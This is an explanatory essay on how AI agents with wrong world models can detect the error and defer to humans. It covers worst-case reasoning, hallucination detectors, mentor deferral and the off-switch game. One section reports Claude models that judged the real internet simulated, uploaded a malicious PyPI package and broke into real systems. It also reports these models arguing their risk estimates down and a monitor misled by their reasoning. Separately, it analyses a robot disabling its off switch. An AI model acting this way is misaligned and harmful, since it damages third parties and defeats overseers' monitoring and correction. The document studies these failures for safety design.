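### Is worst-case reasoning paranoid?

A common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that the worst case is nearly always absurd. For example, a person could have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody should plan the day around that.

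Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about things that are unknowable as well as unknown. For example, one of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does also has no effect on its choices. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to an ordinary betting game and 5% to a hypothesis that allows anything, including a meteor strike. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case for every action is death. This lowers the value of all actions equally, so the agent chooses the action that is best in the ordinary game.

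This reply works if the agent has a prior over the dangers and some hypotheses that limit them. If the designer gives no probabilities for a danger that the agent can avoid by accepting some loss, the agent always accepts that loss, as it did in the mostly safe worlds of Aryal and colleagues' test. How paranoid an infra-Bayesian agent is therefore depends on its hypotheses, and the theory leaves the designer to choose which dangers get probabilities.

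### Caution that grows with unexplained evidence

Lanzani's approach is to make the agent's caution depend on how badly its models have done so far. The agent updates its belief in each model by Bayes' rule, but it values actions with Hansen and Sargent's penalty, which allows for distributions near each model. The penalty θ falls as the agent's concern about misspecification rises:

concern = 1/θ = (log-likelihood ratio) / (c × number of observations).

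The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the best distribution from a much wider range fits the data than the best of the agent's own models does. The constant c sets how poor a fit the agent tolerates.

For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the ratio per toss approaches 0.08, the divergence of the 40% model. With c = 0.1, the concern is 0.81. Betting on tails then has a robust value of −0.19 instead of the 0.2 the model predicts, so the agent doesn't bet. It avoids losing 0.2 per toss but doesn't discover that betting on heads would earn 0.2. If the coin really did land heads 40% of the time, the ratio per toss would shrink to zero, and the agent would bet on tails and earn an average of 0.2 per toss.

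Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, this rule has two properties in a certain class of problems. The agent's long-run average payoff is never much below what it could guarantee whatever the outcomes, and it is close to the best possible if one of the models is nearly right. If the agent's concern responds much more or much less strongly to the evidence, at least one of these properties fails in some problems. An agent with too little concern ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its behaviour settles, while a misspecified agent with too much ends up planning for the worst outcome its models allow. The right c differs from problem to problem, so the engineer has to know something about the decision in advance.

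Varying caution can itself produce cycles. In Lanzani's example, a central bank's model explains the effects of a conservative policy well, so the bank worries less about the model being wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the model predicts, so the bank worries more and returns to the conservative policy. Caution can also make a bias worse. A buyer who doesn't realise that higher asking prices go with better goods already bids too low, and may bid even lower out of concern that the model fits poorly.

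The proof assumes that the environment responds to each action the same way whatever happened before, which excludes lasting damage. It also assumes that the agent's models give some probability to everything that can happen. The machine that fails permanently but never fails in the agent's model violates both assumptions.

Another condition is that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The trap violates this condition because A fits best under action 2 and B under action 1. An agent stuck on action 2 expects 4.5 and gets 4 on average, so its concern never fades. But the results of both actions are equally variable, so the penalty lowers their predicted values by the same amount, and action 2 still looks better. After 100 results, however, the average is typically five standard errors below the prediction, which is enough for anyone checking the model's fit to notice.

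## Noticing that the model is wrong and handing over the decision

An agent that has settled on a bad model often has the data to reject it, as in the trap described above. A deployed agent therefore needs a way to monitor its model and a plan for what to do when the monitor raises an alarm.

### Three warning signals

An agent can check whether its world model is wrong by comparing each observation with the model's prediction, measuring how much several models disagree, or forecasting its own success rate and comparing the forecast with its actual results.

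| Signal | When the agent has it | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at an observation | After acting | Errors about actions the agent hasn't taken, and effects its sensors don't record |
| Disagreement among models | Before acting | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Failing more often than forecast | After several attempts | Harm that doesn't count as failure |

Large errors show up at once. If a robot's model allows for an error of 10 cm in where its steps land, and they land 20 cm from the predicted spot, a single step reveals the error. Errors about rare events take much longer to notice. If the car owner's model puts the monthly risk of driving on at 5% when it is really 10%, it takes about 145 unserviced months, on average, before the records favour the true figure by 20 to 1.

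Success rates combine many small errors into one number. Suppose an agent expects to succeed nine times in ten. If its forecast is right, the chance of six or fewer successes in ten attempts is 1.3%, so such a result is good evidence that something is wrong. But the delivery robot that passes the children's ward completes every delivery, exactly as it forecast, so its success rate doesn't reveal the problem.

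A forecast of success can also be useless as a check before acting. *MiraBench* (2026) tested whether robot world models still predict success after a change that should make the task fail. DreamDojo-2B did so in 60% of clips, so a robot that used it to screen plans would approve most of those bound to fail. Happy Horse did so in 37.9% of clips and Wan2.1-14B in none, but with only about 30 clips per model, Wan2.1-14B's true rate could still be nearly 10%.

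### Predicting where a world model will hallucinate

World models that generate video can hallucinate, which means that their predictions look realistic but depart from what would really happen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks and found three kinds of failure:

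- Perceptual hallucination: the model misreads the scene before predicting anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but add the walls of a maze from its training data.
- Ignored actions: the prediction hardly changes when the action does.
- Scene divergence: the model predicts something physically implausible, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

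Hansen and Wang derive three warning signals from the model without extra training. The first converts a predicted internal state into an image and back, and measures how much the state changes. The second measures how much the prediction still shifts during the last steps of computing it. The third repeats the prediction with different random numbers and measures the spread. Busy scenes raise all three, so they divide each signal by the usual amount of movement in the task.

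On 9,000 held-out sequences, higher signals went with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The signals also identified the tasks on which the model tended to ignore actions or diverge, scoring between 0.87 and 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They add little for divergence, because the amount of movement in the scene scored 0.93 by itself. They add more for ignored actions, where movement alone scored 0.80. This test compares whole tasks, so it doesn't show how well the signals pick out a dangerous moment within a task.

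Even a score of 0.94 allows many false alarms when errors are rare. An alarm with that score might go off for 86% of bad predictions and 14% of good ones. If one prediction in 100 is bad, only about 6% of the alarms will be for bad predictions.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, since their signals were highest in places that the training data rarely included. To test this, they used one of the signals to choose what new data to collect, with 50 trajectories for each of ten unseen tasks, and retrained the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, planning with the model scored 0.276 on these tasks before retraining and 0.325 after. Data from an expert policy or a human player raised the score to 0.362, while 50 trajectories of random actions lowered it to 0.228 and 50 in which the agent did nothing lowered it to 0.163. Each score is based on three episodes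 per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

Some errors come from poor data coverage, but others occur because the data leave out something relevant, as the car owner's logbook leaves out the rattle. A signal that detects a lack of data stays low in the second case.

*MEND* (2026) describes a detector that also locates the part of a predicted scene that looks wrong. A program can then save the case for retraining or correct the prediction immediately by moving the suspicious patches towards states that the detector treats as valid. The corrected prediction is more plausible but can still be false.

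### When the models agree about the wrong future

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that a model's predictions can become more familiar as they become less accurate. They studied the recurrent type of world model used in earlier versions of the Dreamer agent, on four simulated tasks with five training runs each. They trained five extra networks to predict the model's next internal state and measured how much the networks disagreed. They generated 50-step rollouts from the states with the lowest and highest disagreement, and ran the same actions in the true simulator to measure the error in the predicted body positions.

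In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, and the error grew in these rollouts too.

Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the model's rollouts drift back towards situations it was well trained on. For example, a simulated runner might stumble and, a few predicted steps later, be running normally again. The five networks make similar predictions about normal running, so their predictions agree even though the rollout is wrong. Plots of the model's internal states fit this explanation, though the paper presents them as observations, not proof. The rollouts also overestimated rewards, probably because the situations the model learned best are the ones in which a trained agent does well. When the model received a real observation at every step, its reward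 predictions were accurate.

For an agent that penalises uncertainty, as MOPO does, this means that the penalty can shrink as the rollout gets worse.

These results are compatible with those of Hansen and Wang, who mostly compared different sequences or tasks rather than following a signal along a single rollout. High disagreement is a reason to distrust all later predictions in the rollout, and low disagreement late in a rollout doesn't show that the predictions there are accurate. An engineer could carry the highest disagreement value forward until the next real observation, but that wouldn't help with rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement was never high. The engineer can detect those errors only from real observations, which is why Cao and Bansal built their safety filter on observed prediction error.

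### Why an untried action gives no warning

Suppose two models agree about everything except one action that the agent has never taken, which is harmless in one model and fatal in the other. Until the agent takes that action, both models give every observation the same probability, so even after a million steps the odds between them are the same as at the start. During that time the agent sees nothing surprising and succeeds as often as it forecast. If the action is fatal, the agent gets no evidence of this until the harm occurs.

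Disagreement among the agent's models gives a warning only if they happen to differ about the action, and nothing in the data makes them differ. Self-confirming beliefs and Zhu and colleagues' attribution theorem depend on the same gap in the data.

Worst-case planning doesn't guarantee safe decisions if the set of models comes from the agent's own experience. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that earlier robust methods assume approximate knowledge of every transition probability. To get that knowledge, an agent would have to observe every failure the methods are supposed to prevent.

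A few safe trials don't show that the risk is low. Even after 100 trials without an accident, the risk could still be as high as about 3% per trial at 95% confidence. Warning of the danger usually has to come from outside the agent's own record, such as from other people's accidents or from simulated trials, which are safe only if the agent really is in a simulation.

### Four models that were told they were in a simulation

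In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a test machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The effect of almost every action depended on one fact, whether the systems within reach were real or simulated.

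In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", and that a real upload would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its stated reasons were that it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and that the date was in 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

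Anthropic later showed the output of each step, without the context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in 1% of its actions.

Part of this gap could be reasonable, because an agent whose instructions rule out internet access should doubt a single clue that it is on the real internet. But several clues together are stronger evidence. Suppose the agent starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten clues bring the odds to about even, and 20 make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation. If the agent instead explains each clue away and returns to its starting odds, it will never conclude that it is on the real internet, however many clues it sees.

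An internal research model spent much longer on the question and ran tests. It found genuine certificates, but also replies that seemed too fast for a real network, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. No observation can count against that hypothesis, because a perfect replica would produce the same observations as the original, but such a replica is very unlikely to exist. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

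This model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped. That was partly luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of re-runs from the same point.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. In re-runs, it engaged the target about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a banner forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and an operator's note cut it to zero. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also mistook other people's machines for part of the exercise.

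Better beliefs would have helped only if the models acted on them, and it is doubtful that Mythos 5 would have. With extra evidence at one point in the run, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The September assessment instead attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, based partly on experiments graded by other language models. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate.

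### What a small chance of being wrong costs

The researchers interrupted a replay of the Mythos 5 run to ask the model how likely it was that its target was real, and it put the chance at 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.

Some invented numbers show why neither estimate justified going ahead. Suppose solving the exercise is worth 1 and an attack on a real system does harm worth 1,000. Asking an operator costs 0.1 in delay and always gets a correct answer, after which the agent continues only if the target is simulated. If p is the chance that the target is real, continuing is worth

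(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000,

asking is worth (1 − p) × 1 − 0.1, and stopping is worth 0.

| Chance that the target is real | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1% | −9.0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 5% | −49 | 0.85 | 0 |

An agent that uses certainty equivalence plans as if the chance were zero, so it continues. An agent that includes the chance in its calculation chooses to ask at both 5% and 1%, because continuing is better only if the chance is below 0.01%.

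An agent that can argue its own estimate down far enough will always get past this rule, and Mythos 5 often revised its estimate this way when Anthropic asked it follow-up questions. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some possibility of real harm, it went back to claiming there was none. It stopped or limited its actions in 7% of these cases.

The estimate should therefore come from something that doesn't share the agent's reasoning. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of common-mode failure.

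### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that can hand individual decisions to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent has a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes its most probable models, in order, until together they make up more than a fraction β of its belief.
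2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and works out what following the mentor would be worth if both were true.
4. If that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case value is zero.

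Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of the agent asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, the designer can set β so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't have to specify which event is dangerous.

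This way, the lack of data about an untried action can protect the agent. Suppose the agent considers the true model and a copy of it in which a certain event ends all reward forever. If the agent gives the true model 99.9% of its belief and the copy 0.1%, those shares stay the same until the event happens, because no earlier data can distinguish the two models. With β at 0.95, the agent ignores the copy. With β at 0.9995, it keeps the copy in the set and avoids the event, because in the worst case the event would end all reward. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior trapped AIXI with the same kind of belief, but here the mentor can refute the copy by causing the event safely.

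The drawback is that the agent treats harmless novelties the same way as disasters. The guarantee also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, so this agent isn't misspecified in the sense used here. A second assumption is that every reward the agent actually receives exceeds some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every computable model, which makes the first assumption easy to accept but makes the agent impossible to run. The guarantee also doesn't limit what the mentor does.

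They also give a reason to let the mentor act and not merely approve. A mentor who only reviews the agent's proposals may fail to recognise that a complicated plan leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have come up with that plan.

### When uncertainty is a reason to accept correction

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure whether a certain action, worth U to the person, would be good. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

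A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, and it is greater if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In this game, the robot is usually unsure what the person wants, but it could equally be unsure about a fact about the world that the person knows.

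People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the action is worth.

| Robot's belief about the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 10, 20% chance of −20 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 99% chance of 10, 1% chance of −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| Certainly 10 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never strictly better |
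| 99% chance of 10, 1% chance of −1,000 | −0.1 | 9.9 − 19.9e | 50% |

A robot that is certain what to do has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Sometimes this is the right result, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But it also means that a robot's reason to accept correction weakens as it learns, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

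Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a misspecified prior can remove the robot's reason to accept correction. Suppose the action's true value is −20, but the robot's prior allows only positive values. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can interpret this only as a mistake, and the best action in its model is to disable the switch. Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't fix this, because a value that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the robot has no reason to accept correction when it most needs it.

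One reply is to use a broader prior. In the last row of the table, a 1% chance of a very large harm is enough to make the robot wait even for a person who is wrong almost half the time. But this works only if someone thinks to include that harm in the prior.

Smitha Milli and colleagues argue in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot can sometimes detect that its model of the person is inadequate. Suppose a robot is certain that each of ten proposals is good and assumes that the person errs 5% of the time. Under that model, the chance that the person blocks six of them is less than one in 300,000. If this happens, the robot should stop relying on the model and obey. This works only if the person has several chances to object while the switch still functions. It also fails if the person approves bad proposals, because the robot expects approval.

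Neither reply covers a robot whose first serious mistake is irreversible. In that case, engineers have to build an off switch that works whatever the robot believes, rather than rely on the robot's incentive to allow shutdown.

### Stop, ask, test or continue

The designer has to decide in advance what the agent does when a signal suggests that its model is wrong.

| Response | When it makes sense | When it fails |
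|---|---|---|
| Continue | Feedback can reverse any likely harm | The first mistake is permanent |
| Test | A harmless trial would turn out differently under the rival models | The models predict the same result for every safe trial |
| Ask | Someone knows more than the agent and can answer in time | The person can't judge the plan, or the answer comes too late |
| Stop | The system stays safe without control | Stopping causes harm |

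Testing is often the easiest response, but when a model assumed it was using a perfect replica of the internet, testing couldn't settle whether it was right, though an operator could have done so in one sentence.

Asking takes time. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s covers 200 m in the ten seconds a person takes to respond but needs only 40 m to stop, so it should brake first and then ask. Asking also takes attention. If an alarm goes off for 14% of good predictions and the agent makes 10,000 predictions a day, someone has to deal with about 1,400 false alarms a day and will probably start approving them without reading them. The calculation with invented numbers suggests that the agent should ask only when the chance of harm multiplied by its size outweighs the time and attention that asking takes.

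Stopping can be unsafe, because many systems need control to stay safe. In the earlier room example, switching the controller off lets deviations keep growing. A driverless car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Stopping also doesn't undo earlier actions. If Mythos 5 had stopped right after publishing its package, the package would still have stayed online until PyPI removed it. A safe stop therefore has to be planned, with a fallback controller where the system needs one and a report of anything that others have to undo.

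The timing of the check also matters. In Anthropic's re-runs, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to attack only the listed systems was the latest item in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A check immediately before each irreversible action is therefore likely to work better than an instruction at the start.

Finally, the agent needs a working way to end the task. Anthropic re-ran the internal research model from the point where its target had gone offline, this time with a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model used the command within four turns in every re-run. The early version of Opus 4.6 already had such a command and tried to use it when its target became unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and the model went on to break into a stranger's machine.
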